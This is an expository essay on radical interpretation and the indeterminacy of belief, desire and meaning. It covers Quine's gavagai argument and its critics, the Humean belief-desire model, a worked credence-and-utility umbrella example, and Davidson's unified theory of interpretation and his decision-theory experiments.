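# Radical interpretation, the intentional stance and the indeterminacy of belief and desire

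## Why behaviour alone does not show what a person wants

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a person believes, wants and means with no prior knowledge of any of the three. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised the problem in 1960 by imagining a translator faced with a completely unknown language. His student Donald Davidson extended it from translating sentences to interpreting the speaker, and David Lewis and Daniel Dennett later gave their own versions. In Dennett's version, the intentional stance, we predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Quine and Davidson both concluded that there will always be rival interpretations and that nothing objective makes one of them right, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains.

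Even among people who share a language, different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same action. Ruth picks up an umbrella on her way out. She may expect rain and mildly dislike getting wet, or she may think rain unlikely but hate getting wet so much that she won't risk it. A neighbour watching from the window could not tell which is true.

### Belief and desire as a pair

Both stories about Ruth follow the belief-desire model, which explains an action by a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it. It is also called the Humean model, after David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act. In his example, a merchant adds up what he owes someone, but the arithmetic moves him only because he wants to pay the debt and go to market. Reasoning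 shows which causes have which effects, but wanting or dreading those effects is what moves us to act. Hume then argued that reason cannot restrain a passion either, since only a contrary impulse could do that and reason produces none, so he called reason "the slave of the passions".

Hume also argued that passions cannot conflict with the truth because, unlike beliefs, they do not represent how things are. He allowed that a desire can rest on a false belief. I may long for a fruit because I think it is delicious, for example, and stop longing for it once you convince me that it isn't. But he held that when no false belief is involved, no preference is contrary to reason, even preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

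If reason forbids no basic desire, an interpreter can make almost any behaviour fit almost any belief by ascribing a strange enough desire. Excluding the strange desires requires some other ground, such as the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should find people largely rational and right by the interpreter's own standards. People cannot always tell what they want by looking inward, either. Hume observed that calm desires, such as kindness to children, stir so little feeling that people mistake them for reason, and that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel.

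Davidson gave the model its modern form in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). On his account, a person's reason for doing something consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. In his best-known example, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that the switch will do it. Unknown to him, he also alerts a prowler in the bushes. His one movement was intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under "alerting the prowler". A film of his hand would not show the difference, because it lies in what he believed and wanted.

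Davidson also claimed that reasons are causes. People often have several reasons for an action and act on only one of them. A man might have reason to visit his aunt both because he loves her and because she is rich. If he visits her out of love, Davidson would say that his love caused the visit and his greed did not. So the reason someone acted on is the one that caused the behaviour, and an onlooker sees the behaviour but not its cause.

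A movement may not be an intentional action even if the right belief and desire caused it. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes a case that Davidson described after his 1963 paper. A climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of the man hanging from his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Speaks notes that the 1963 paper offers only necessary conditions for intentional action. Nobody has found it easy to say what more is needed for a belief and desire to cause an action "in the right way".

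Few philosophers define desire simply as a disposition to bring something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains that, on this definition, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. The usual alternative defines a desire for something as a disposition to do whatever one *believes* will bring it about. Janet, who wants a yellow mango, will go to the fridge if she thinks there is one in it, and to the shop if she thinks the shop has one. This definition is much better, but it relies on belief. To infer Janet's desire from her walk to the fridge, an observer must already know what she thinks the fridge contains.

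### Telling beliefs from desires

Even if belief and desire always work together, the standard way to distinguish them is by direction of fit. People should make their beliefs match the world, whereas they try to make the world match their desires. The idea goes back to the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) summarises her example. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may contain the same words, but the detective corrects his list if it doesn't match the basket, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket if it doesn't match his list.

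Michael Smith, a defender of the Humean model, tried in 1994 to turn this picture into a test. Roughly, when someone has a perception that things are not a certain way, a belief that they are that way tends to disappear, while a desire that they be that way tends to last and to prompt the person to do something about it. Sobel and Copp's *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001) gives counterexamples for both belief and desire. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes that the road is dry, because he knows about such illusions. Sue roots for the San Francisco 49ers only while they are winning, so her desire that they do well disappears on bad news, as a belief would.

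Counting only perceptions that the person accepts as evidence would deal with the driver's case, but accepting something as evidence already involves believing something about it, so the test for belief would presuppose belief. Sobel and Copp argue that direction of fit therefore cannot explain the difference between beliefs and desires without circularity, though they do not deny that the two differ or that different standards apply to them. If they are right, an observer cannot sort Ruth's states of mind one at a time by watching how each responds to evidence, because how any one of them responds depends on what else she believes.

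Some philosophers reject the Humean model's demand for a separate desire. Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that if the prospect of future happiness moves me to act, I count as wanting to be happy, but this "desire" may follow from the fact that I was moved and need not have helped to move me. John McDowell took the same view in 1978. Pigden replies in *A Niggle at Nagel* that the argument defeats at most one weak argument for the Humean view and does not show that no desire helped cause the action. Even if Nagel is right, an interpreter still cannot tell from behaviour alone whether someone who helps a stranger wants the stranger to be well or merely judges that helping is good, because both states can produce the same help.

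### The umbrella in numbers

Numbers make Ruth's case more precise. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for something she is sure is false to 1 for something she is sure is true. A utility measures how much she wants an outcome, and is negative for outcomes she wants to avoid. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by her credence that the action will lead to it. In decision theory, a rational person picks the action with the highest expected utility. If every outcome has negative utility, this is the action with the lowest expected loss.

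Suppose that carrying the umbrella has a disutility of 1 for Ruth, whether or not it rains, and keeps her completely dry. Staying dry without it has a disutility of 0. The "gloomy" interpretation of her is that she expects rain, and the "fussy" interpretation is that she can't bear to get wet.

| | Gloomy | Fussy |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Cost of getting wet | 3 | 18 |
| Expected loss without the umbrella | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 |
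| Loss from carrying the umbrella | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss without it, once she is certain of rain | 3 | 18 |

On both interpretations she takes the umbrella, because 1.8 is more than 1. Her choice shows only that her credence in rain multiplied by the disutility of getting wet is more than 1, not that it is 1.8. An observer could narrow the range by offering her heavier and heavier umbrellas. If she accepts one that has a disutility of 1.7 to carry and refuses one that has a disutility of 1.9, the product must be between those values. But this experiment cannot determine the two factors separately. A credence of 0.9 and a disutility of 2 would explain her choices as well as a credence of 0.2 and a disutility of 9.

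Suppose the observer tells Ruth that it is certain to rain. If she believes it, her credence goes to 1, and her expected loss without an umbrella becomes 3 if she is gloomy and 18 if she is fussy. She would still carry the umbrella either way, so the observer also needs a choice where the difference matters. Suppose she has left the umbrella at the office, and going back for it would mean a loss of 10. She will walk home in the rain if she is gloomy and go back if she is fussy.

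Whether that settles the question depends on how Ruth learns from evidence. If she walks home, she could still be fussy, provided she distrusts forecasts and the news raised her credence in rain only to 0.5, since her expected loss would then be 9, which is less than 10. If she goes back, she could still have been gloomy beforehand, provided hearing about the rain made her mind it more and raised her loss from getting wet from 3 to 12. To rule out these possibilities, the observer has to assume that Ruth takes the forecast at face value and that news changes her beliefs without changing what she basically wants. The second assumption fits Hume's picture well, since his longing for the fruit went away only because it rested on a belief about the taste. But Sue's loyalty to the 49ers shows that news can sometimes change what a person basically wants.

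Other choices would help. If Ruth cares about money equally in wet and dry weather, her bets on rain are some evidence of her credence in rain. Representation theorems also prove that credences and utilities can describe any preferences that meet certain conditions. But each of these methods relies on assumptions about Ruth that we can't get from what she did with her umbrella.

### A fact out of reach, or no fact

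So far the umbrella example shows only underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits more than one hypothesis, though one of them may still be true. Ruth may in fact have a credence of 0.6, even if her neighbour hasn't seen enough to know it. Similarly, two theories of how a valley formed can fit every rock anyone has dug up, but geologists don't conclude that there is no fact about how it formed.

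Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that no fact makes one of the rival hypotheses the only correct one. If Ruth's attitudes are indeterminate between gloomy and fussy, an observer who knew everything about her would be no better placed to choose than the neighbour is.

In 1968 the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had no good reason to move from the claim that evidence underdetermines translation to the stronger claim that there is no fact about which translation is right. Evidence underdetermines every scientific theory, Chomsky argued, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about tables and trees, and he saw no reason to treat meaning differently. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine's move from one to the other rests on his physicalism, the view that there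 are facts about a subject only if the physical facts fix them. Temperature meets this condition, since the average kinetic energy of a gas's molecules fixes its temperature. Quine thought that translation does not, because rival translations of a speaker's words would still fit even after we had chosen a complete theory of nature and so fixed every physical fact.

The argument needs two steps to apply to Ruth. The first is to show that the gloomy and fussy interpretations both fit all the relevant facts, including everything she would do in situations that never arise. My umbrella example doesn't come close to showing that. The second is a view about which facts are relevant. For translation, Quine counted only a speaker's observable behaviour and dispositions to behave. Someone who thinks the wiring of Ruth's brain also bears on what she believes could accept physicalism, agree that her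 behaviour fits both interpretations, and still hold that one of them is true.

The positions in this debate differ on whether there is any fact about what a person believes and wants beyond what all the evidence settles. On one view there is, and Ruth is either gloomy or fussy even if nobody can ever find out which. On another, "gloomy" and "fussy" describe a single fact equally well, so someone who asks which she really is has mistaken a difference in description for a difference in Ruth. On the third, which Quine held about translation, there is no further fact to know. Davidson, Lewis, Dennett and their realist critics disagree about which view is right for belief and desire, and much of their disagreement is about what should count as evidence.

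## Quine: there is no fact about the one correct translation

Ruth's neighbour could ask her whether she expects rain, but her answer will help him only if he knows what her words mean. Quine argued that no fact picks out one correct account of what anyone's words mean. He thought there were no meanings for words to label, and *Quine’s indeterminacies* (2013) quotes him calling the opposing view "the myth of a museum". In that view, meanings are the exhibits and words are their labels. Switching to another language changes only the labels, and a translation is correct if both labels belong to the same exhibit.

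### Translating from scratch

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist translating an unfamiliar language with no interpreter and no related language to help her. She can observe only what the speakers do and say and what is happening around them. A rabbit runs past, a man says "Gavagai", and she writes down "There's a rabbit" as a first guess.

"Gavagai" might also mean "animal" or "white". To find out, she asks "Gavagai?" in front of various things and notes whether the man assents or dissents. She needs to know his words for yes and no to do this. Quine suggested that she repeat the man's statements back to him. If he usually answers "Evet", then "Evet" probably means yes.

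She is trying to discover what Quine called the sentence's stimulus meaning. It consists of all the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to the sentence and all those that would prompt him to dissent. A stimulation is a pattern of sensory input, such as the light that reaches his eyes over a few seconds. Quine used stimulations instead of rabbits because a good fake rabbit would also prompt assent, and a real one in bad light might not.

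What people know also affects the stimulus meanings of their sentences. Quine imagined a local fly that lives near rabbits. When the villagers see it above a rustle in the grass, they assent to "Gavagai?", but the linguist, who has never heard of the fly, would not assent to "Is that a rabbit?". Quine doubted that any experiment could separate what a word means from what everyone in the community knows about the thing, even though we want to say that the villagers mean the same as the linguist and just know more about rabbits.

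This matters least for observation sentences, such as "That's red", on which nearly all speakers give the same verdict in the same circumstances. "That's a bachelor" is a poor example, because two people looking at the same face may disagree if only one of them knows the man. Quine thought the linguist could translate observation sentences with only the ordinary risk of generalising from samples. She can also identify some logical words, such as a word for "not", which turns a sentence people assent to into one they dissent from.

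To get any further, she has to divide what she hears into words and pair them with English words and constructions. Quine called these pairings analytical hypotheses. Together they form a translation manual, which provides an English sentence for every sentence of the language. His thesis was that linguists could write different manuals that all fit everything the speakers are disposed to say but translate many sentences in ways that are not even loosely equivalent. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, adds a test, which is that each manual works by itself, but a translator who kept switching between them would produce translations that no longer fit the facts.

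### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

Even if the linguist is right that the *sentence* "Gavagai" means "There's a rabbit", the *word* "gavagai" may not refer to rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the rabbit's head. Someone whose word referred to undetached rabbit parts would therefore assent to "Gavagai?" in exactly the same circumstances as someone whose word referred to rabbits. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one. Quine called this the inscrutability of reference. Brahm's *On Katz and Indeterminacy of Translation* notes that Quine later described arguing from it to the indeterminacy of translation as "pressing from below".

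The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask, "Is this gavagai the same as that one?" If the man says yes, he seems to be talking about whole rabbits, since the ear and the foot are different parts of one rabbit. But her question relies on her translation of the local expression for "is the same as". If that expression means "is part of the same rabbit as", he can say yes and still be talking about rabbit parts. If she points to two different rabbits, he will say no on either translation. She can offset a change in her translation of one expression by changing her translation of the other, much as a strong dislike of getting wet offset a low credence in rain in Ruth's case.

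The British philosopher Gareth Evans objected in 1975 that this gets harder once speakers combine words. Suppose they assent to "white gavagai" when they see a white rabbit, but not when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. The foot is a white rabbit part, so if "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts, they ought to assent in both cases. A translator could reply that their word for "white" means "part of a white animal". But the speakers also call huts and clouds white, so the translator would need another adjustment for those. Christopher Hookway defended Quine in 1988. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a translator can always find a further adjustment that fits, and that nothing prevents us from supposing the speakers think that way, however odd the result.

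Who is right depends on what a translation manual has to do. If it only has to match what people would say, Hookway's defence is hard to refute. But speakers learn a limited number of words and immediately understand new combinations of them. If a manual also has to explain this ability, it does so less well when it needs a new exception for huts and another for clouds. Quine knew that linguists prefer to translate short words as words for whole, conspicuous things, but he regarded this as a practical rule for linguists, not a law about speakers.

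Quine also came to think that his readers had paid too much attention to the rabbit example. Raatikainen (2005), in *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation*, quotes Quine's later comment that the sentence "Gavagai" translates "firmly enough", and that the example shows only that the reference of the word is open. Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts are present on the same occasions, so the sentence is true in the same circumstances whichever of them the word refers to. Quine wanted to show, in addition, that one acceptable manual could translate a sentence as something true while another translated it as something false.

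### Two translators who share a theory

In 1970 Quine gave a different argument, which he called "pressing from above". It starts from the fact that scientists never test a claim by itself. When an experiment gives an unexpected result, they can give up the claim, or they can blame the instruments or some other assumption. Different choices lead to different theories, and Quine thought that some of these theories would make the same predictions about every possible observation.

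Suppose, for example, that Newton's physics were true and that two complete theories of nature differed on only one point. According to theory A, the universe as a whole is at rest in absolute space. According to theory B, everything is also moving through absolute space at the same constant velocity. In Newton's physics, a steady motion that everything shares has no observable effects, so no experiment could distinguish A from B.

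Two translators who both believe A visit a community that has its own physicists. They translate all the observation sentences the same way, but one interprets the local physicists as believing A and the other interprets them as believing B. Where one writes "The universe is at rest", the other writes "The universe is drifting" and changes the rest of the translation manual to match. The translators don't disagree about nature, since they both believe A. On Quine's view, the speakers' behaviour doesn't favour either translation, since A and B are compatible with exactly the same observation sentences.

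So far this shows only that the translators cannot tell who is right. But they have accepted a complete theory of nature, which leaves no physical fact undecided. If the choice between their manuals is still open, the physical facts do not determine which manual is correct. Since Quine is a physicalist, he concludes that there is no fact about which one is correct.

### Chomsky's objection and Kirk's dilemma

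Chomsky saw the indeterminacy of translation as only the underdetermination that every science faces. He took Quine to be allowing physicists a tentative theory that goes beyond the evidence while refusing one to linguists. In his *Replies* (1968), Quine said that he had refused linguists nothing. Physicists answer theoretical questions from the theory they hold, and linguists report what someone said from the translation manual they use. In both cases an incompatible alternative would fit all possible evidence.

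Quine said the difference is that physics is "an ultimate parameter". When we ask what the world is like, we have nothing more basic than our best theory of nature, so we accept it and reason from there. But even if we hold that theory fixed, Quine argued, it doesn't settle how to translate someone.

This reply explains how indeterminacy differs from underdetermination, but it doesn't show that translation is indeterminate. Geology is no more basic than linguistics, yet if we knew every physical fact, including past ones, we would know how a valley formed. Chomsky's supporters can say the same about meaning. Peterson (2022) reports in *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination* that some critics accept Quine's thesis but think it "innocent", because they see it as ordinary underdetermination in linguistics. McGinn points out in *Determinacy of Translation* that space could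 conceivably be Einsteinian whenever we test it and Newtonian the rest of the time. Nobody concludes from this that there is no fact about what space is like, and he finds indeterminacy about the mind no more credible.

Quine argued that facts about the brain would not settle which translation is correct. He was willing to grant that a bilingual's nervous system links each sentence of one language with a sentence of the other. But a second bilingual could have different links, and so translate differently, while speaking both languages just as the first does. The links show which translation manual each person uses, and Quine saw no reason to call either manual the correct one. He was assuming that a difference in the brain is irrelevant to meaning if it makes no difference to how people speak each language. His realist critics reject that assumption, and some, such as John Searle, add that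 we know what we mean without translating it.

The British philosopher Robert Kirk argued in 1986 that the argument from above cannot work by itself, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his objection as a dilemma. The translators are free to choose between A and B only if a correct translation has to match observation sentences and nothing more. If that is all it has to do, translation is already indeterminate, and the rival theories of physics add nothing to the argument. If it has to do more, some further fact may show that the local physicists believe A. I think Kirk is right that the example with the two theories illustrates indeterminacy but doesn't independently prove it.

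Quine later gave up the version in which one of the two theories is our own. Raatikainen quotes him as saying in 1979 that he had lost his "liking" for it, because when writing a manual he would favour agreement between the speakers and himself. By that rule, both translators should interpret the local physicists as believing A. But the rule makes A the correct interpretation only if it is part of what it is to have a belief, rather than just a convenience for translators.

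### What the thesis rests on

Philosophers still disagree about Quine's main reason for holding that translation is indeterminate. Martin and Smith remarked on how many interpretations of him there were in *On the Nature and Relevance of Indeterminacy* (1974). Brahm describes a third argument, which has two premises. The first is that the meaning of a sentence consists in the experiences that would confirm or disconfirm it. The second is that most theoretical sentences have no such experiences of their own, because we can test them only together with other sentences. If both are true, most theoretical sentences have no meaning of their own for a translation to preserve.

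Raatikainen thinks Quine's main argument was about how people learn languages. Children are not born knowing a language and cannot read minds, so they learn what words mean by observing how other people use them and by having their own attempts corrected. Since they learn everything there is to know about meaning this way, there is nothing in meaning beyond observable use. But incompatible translation manuals can fit all of that use, so nothing makes one of them the correct one. Quine counted blushing, stammering, running away and local customs as use, as well as assent and dissent.

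This argument doesn't depend on physicalism, which Quine eventually called "irrelevant" to the thesis. Even someone who believed in immaterial minds would have to accept indeterminacy if words got their meanings only from public use. That makes the argument harder to avoid in one way, but it also makes it rely heavily on the claim that meaning contains nothing beyond what a learner can observe.

Raatikainen rejects that claim by appealing to externalism, the view that what our words refer to depends partly on our surroundings. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. Before modern chemistry, people there would have used "water" just as people here did, but they would have been referring to a different liquid. If so, translating their word as ours would be a mistake, even though neither group's dispositions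 to speak would reveal it. Raatikainen says that this leaves less room for indeterminacy but doesn't prove that there is none. Externalism seems less helpful with Quine's rabbit example. The two liquids are on different planets, but a rabbit and its undetached parts are always in the same place, so the speaker's surroundings don't obviously favour either translation.

The thesis also lacks a worked example. Quine admitted in 1960 that he couldn't offer two complete rival manuals for a real language, because writing the second would mean doing the whole job of translation again. He later called the thesis a plausible "conjecture". Dolan (1967) argued that the thesis does not follow from Quine's analysis of radical translation. Quine had good grounds to say that the observation sentences leave most of a manual open, but the thesis is the much bigger claim that everything the speakers would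 ever say or do leaves it open too. Bostrom finds no good argument on either side and suspects that the degree of indeterminacy is not very high.

### Translation in practice, and reports of belief

Quine said that translation is "often right, often wrong", and that his indeterminacy thesis means only that right translations can differ sharply. In practice, the linguist imagines herself in the speaker's position and asks what she would say there. If her translation manual has people asserting and denying the same thing, she should suspect the manual before the people. This is the principle of charity, and it explains why she would choose "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part".

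Bostrom quotes Quine's later list of what else guides the translator. She expects successive remarks to be connected somehow. She prefers to ascribe beliefs that are reasonable or that fit how the speakers live, and a grammar simple enough for them to have learned. Quine thought that there is nothing more to meaning than what these "fumbling procedures" produce. He also saw that they can conflict, since she may be able to avoid ascribing a bizarre belief only by ascribing a bizarre grammar. The speakers' behaviour doesn't settle how she should weigh one against the other. Similarly, people's behaviour doesn't settle how much of it a program that infers their goals should attribute to odd goals and how much to bad planning. Bostrom replies that the translator should ascribe the beliefs and meanings that the speakers could plausibly have, given their psychology. That is sensible advice, but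 it can pick out one correct translation manual only if psychology can establish what people believe without already relying on a manual.

If translation is indeterminate, so are reports of what people believe. To report that a foreign physicist believes that the universe is drifting, we have to put into English what he would say in his own language, so our report depends on a translation manual. In his *Replies*, Quine agreed with the American philosopher Gilbert Harman that beliefs are attitudes to sentences, not to propositions independent of any language, and that they are states of the nervous system. So he could accept that the physicist is in some real state that helps explain what he says, while denying that the state has a uniquely correct description in our sentences.

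Quine thought the same was true between speakers of one language. Ruth's neighbour assumes that her word "rain" means what his does, and for Quine this is just the most convenient manual. The neighbour could perversely translate her English into his in some other way and ascribe very strange opinions to her, without contradicting anything she would ever say. Her answer "I expect rain" therefore supports the gloomy interpretation only if he uses the ordinary manual.

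Still, this argument doesn't show that there is no fact about whether Ruth is gloomy or fussy. Both interpretations can use the ordinary manual and agree about what "rain" means, while disagreeing about how strongly she expects rain. Someone who thinks her credence and utility are also indeterminate needs a separate argument.

Quine compared reporting someone's beliefs and desires to acting. When we quote people word for word, we report a sound, almost as we might report a bird call. When we report what they believe or want, we imagine being in their state of mind and say what we would naturally say in it. We do this even for a mouse, which has no words. How closely the report has to match depends on why we give it, so the same report may count as true in one conversation and false in another.

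The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano held that nobody can explain talk of beliefs and desires in other terms, and he concluded that the mind needs a science of its own. Quine accepted the premise but concluded that such a science would be empty. In the strictest scientific account of the world, he would mention only the physical make-up and behaviour of organisms, leaving out beliefs and desires. He still used the words in daily life and thought that in practice nobody could do without them.

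## Davidson: belief, desire and meaning are interpreted together

What people say depends both on what they mean by their words and on what they believe. So Ruth's neighbour needs to know what her words mean to learn from them what she believes, and needs to know what she believes to learn what they mean. If she looks at a wet window and says "It's raining", he takes her to be talking about rain because he assumes that she has noticed it. Donald Davidson built his theory of interpretation around this mutual dependence. A radical interpreter starts out knowing neither the meanings nor the beliefs, and Davidson concluded that the interpreter has to work out both at once. He later added desire as a third unknown.

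### From sentences held true to meanings

At the start, all Davidson's interpreter knows about the speaker's state of mind is which sentences the speaker holds true and when. She can often tell that the speaker holds a sentence true without understanding it, just as a tourist who knows no Hungarian can tell that a stranger is sincerely asserting something in it.

Suppose the interpreter notices that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, when it is raining near him, and that on other days he holds it true when it rains and not otherwise. She tentatively concludes that "Es regnet", when Kurt says it, is true if and only if it is raining near him at the time. She relates the sentence directly to the rain, which she and Kurt can both see, whereas Quine's linguist would have recorded the stimulation of Kurt's senses.

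Her conclusion has a form that Davidson took from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who showed in 1933 how to define truth for a formal language. A Tarski-style theory starts from a finite list of axioms about what words refer to and how they combine. One axiom might be that "Schnee" refers to snow, and another that "ist weiss" applies to white things. Together they entail that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. With further axioms, including ones for words like "und", the theory entails a statement of this kind for every sentence of the language, including sentences nobody has ever said. Davidson wanted a theory that covers new sentences because people can understand sentences they have never heard before.

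Tarski took translation for granted and used it to define truth, whereas Davidson used truth to explain meaning. This created a problem, because a statement of when a sentence is true can be correct without giving the sentence's meaning. Since snow is white and grass is green, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, but the German sentence doesn't mean that grass is green. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Davidson, he had two replies. First, a theory on which "Schnee" refers to grass will give wrong results for other sentences, such as "Das ist Schnee" said by someone pointing at a snowdrift. Second, the theory's statements have to hold as laws, so they must also be right about other possible circumstances. If snow were black, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false even if grass were still green.

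This works only if Kurt usually notices when it is raining. The interpreter assumes that he does under the principle of charity, which for Davidson has two parts. Coherence means assuming that Kurt's beliefs mostly fit together logically. This helps the interpreter find his words for "not", "and" and "all", because she can look for words that, read this way, make the sentences he holds true consistent. Correspondence means assuming that his beliefs about what is in plain view are mostly true, as she sees it, and are about the things that cause them.

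She doesn't have to agree with him about everything. If a rabbit runs past behind Kurt's back, she shouldn't credit him with knowing about it. She uses her first guesses about his beliefs to assign some meanings, then uses those meanings to correct the guesses, and continues until the beliefs and meanings fit together.

Correspondence requires a way to choose among a belief's causes. Rain causes light to reach Kurt's eyes, the light makes nerves fire, and the firing helps cause his belief, yet the belief is about rain, not nerves. In the essays collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson argued that a second person narrows the choice. When two people see a lion and both hide, the lion is the nearest cause they share, because different light rays and nerve cells are involved in each person's reaction. Davidson called this triangulation. He thought it also gave people the idea of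 error, since one person may react to a half-hidden lion as he normally reacts to a gazelle, and the other can see that he is wrong.

### Choice experiments at Stanford

Davidson had encountered a problem with the same structure before he wrote about language. He moved to Stanford in January 1951, where his colleagues Patrick Suppes and J. C. C. McKinsey taught him decision theory. There he rediscovered a result that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had found in the 1920s. Ramsey wanted to measure credences and utilities but could observe only choices, which depend on both.

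His solution was to look first for an event that the person thinks is as likely as not. Suppose Ruth prefers tea to coffee and cares how a coin lands only because of what she will get. We let her choose between two gambles, one that gives her tea on heads and coffee on tails, and one that does the reverse. If she has no preference between them, she must think heads and tails equally likely. We can then use the coin to measure her utilities. If she is indifferent between cocoa for certain and an even chance of tea or coffee, the utility of cocoa for her is halfway between those of tea and coffee. Once we know enough of her utilities, we can work out her other credences from her preferences between other gambles.

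Davidson and Suppes tried this in the laboratory with the psychologist Sidney Siegel, and reported the results in *Decision Making: An Experimental Approach* (1957). Some people favour heads or tails, so the experimenters used a die with one nonsense syllable on three of its faces and another on the other three. Subjects chose among gambles for small sums of money, and most chose consistently enough that the experimenters could construct a utility scale for them.

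In a 1976 essay on the philosopher Carl Hempel, Davidson described another experiment, in which people chose between the same pairs of options over several sessions. The options were too complicated for people to remember their earlier choices, and they learned nothing about their winnings until the end. At first many of them chose in circles, taking A over B, B over C and C over A. This pattern gradually disappeared, though nobody had corrected the participants. Davidson concluded that no theory that treats preferences as fixed could predict such choices accurately, because merely choosing changed what people chose later.

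Davidson also found almost no circles, even at the start, when he counted the option a person chose most often from each pair as the one they really preferred. It looked as if people had consistent values all along and got better at acting on them. Pooling the choices would hide random slips but not a settled circular preference, so this is some evidence for his reading. He couldn't construct a formal theory to explain what he found, and he gave up experimental psychology.

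The experiments also had a weakness that mattered for his later work. The experimenter described the options in words and assumed that the subject understood them the same way. Davidson wrote that experimental results had repeatedly challenged this assumption. A subject who makes a strange choice between two bets may have inconsistent preferences, or may have understood one of the descriptions differently. Decision theory therefore depended on an interpretation of the subject's language that it did not supply.

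### One theory for all three

In a 1980 essay, Davidson proposed what he called a unified theory of thought, meaning and action. The interpreter's evidence is now that the speaker would rather one sentence were true than another. She might learn that Kurt would rather "Die Sonne scheint" were true than "Es regnet", without knowing what either sentence means. Davidson aimed to use many such preferences to work out Kurt's credences, his utilities and the meanings of his words.

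The interpreter begins with the logical words. A trivial truth, such as "It will rain or it won't", is neither good nor bad news. If Kurt would welcome news that it will rain, he can't consistently welcome news that it won't. So a sentence and its negation can't both rank above a trivial truth, or both rank below one. Davidson used this pattern to look for an expression that means "not both", because logicians can define "not", "and" and "or" in terms of it.

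She can then calculate Ruth's credences and utilities by adapting Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which deals with preferences about what is true and doesn't require gambles. Suppose she finds that rain tomorrow has a utility of −3 for Ruth and no rain has a utility of 1, on a scale where a trivial truth has a utility of 0. The trivial truth "It will rain or it won't" covers both possibilities, so its utility is the average of theirs, weighted by Ruth's credence in each. That average is 0 only if Ruth's credence in rain is 0.25, since 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 1 = 0.

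The interpreter works out meanings last, by looking at what is happening when Kurt's credence in a sentence rises or falls and applying charity. If his credence in "Es regnet" is high when it rains and low when it doesn't, the sentence is probably about rain. For sentences about things nobody can see, she looks at what he counts as evidence for them. In *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, Rabinowicz quotes Davidson's example of a sentence that seems to mean that there is a patter on the roof. Giving it a high credence should raise the speaker's credence in the sentence that seems to mean that it is raining. Davidson wanted degrees of belief because knowing only which sentences Kurt holds true would not reveal these connections.

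Davidson wanted to show that an interpreter could in principle work out what a speaker believes, wants and means without already knowing any of the three. He said that he was not describing how people actually come to understand each other.

Rabinowicz doubts that Davidson succeeded. The Swedish logician Stig Kanger had already persuaded Davidson that an earlier way of finding the logical words would fail, and Rabinowicz shows that the final version has gaps too. An expression meaning "neither … nor" would pass Davidson's test for "not both", so Rabinowicz adds a condition to rule it out. An expression meaning "it is impossible that both" would also pass, but the interpreter could guess that it means "not both" and drop the guess if the rest of the theory didn't work.

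Rabinowicz's main objection, which is harder to answer, is that the mathematical result behind the calculation of credences and utilities requires an extremely rich set of things to have preferences about. For every consistent proposition in the set there must be a stronger one, and for every infinite collection of propositions there must be one that is true exactly when all of them are true. No language has enough sentences to meet both requirements. Davidson accepted some indeterminacy, so an approximate result might have been enough, but Rabinowicz points out that Davidson never tried to prove one. Davidson's plan for recovering belief, desire and meaning together therefore has a gap in its middle step.

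### Charity as a condition of having a mind

Quine treated charity as a guide for translators, which they could override if a different translation was much simpler. Davidson thought that interpreters had no choice about it. His reason was holism, the claim that an attitude has its content only as part of a system of attitudes. Suppose someone says he believes that it will rain, but denies that rain is wet, falls, comes from clouds or has anything to do with water. Nothing seems to make his belief a belief about rain. A person can be wrong about when it will rain, or even about what causes it, only if he is right about enough other things for his mistake to be about rain.

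Davidson made a similar argument about rationality. When we measure length, we assume that if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. If our results contradicted this, we would no longer be justified in assigning lengths. Similarly, if Ruth seemed to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, all at once, it would be unclear what her preferences were. Davidson allowed that people are sometimes irrational, and wrote about weakness of will, but he thought that we can recognise irrationality only in someone who mostly makes sense. If we couldn't find a largely coherent and true set of beliefs in a creature, we would have no grounds for saying that it had beliefs.

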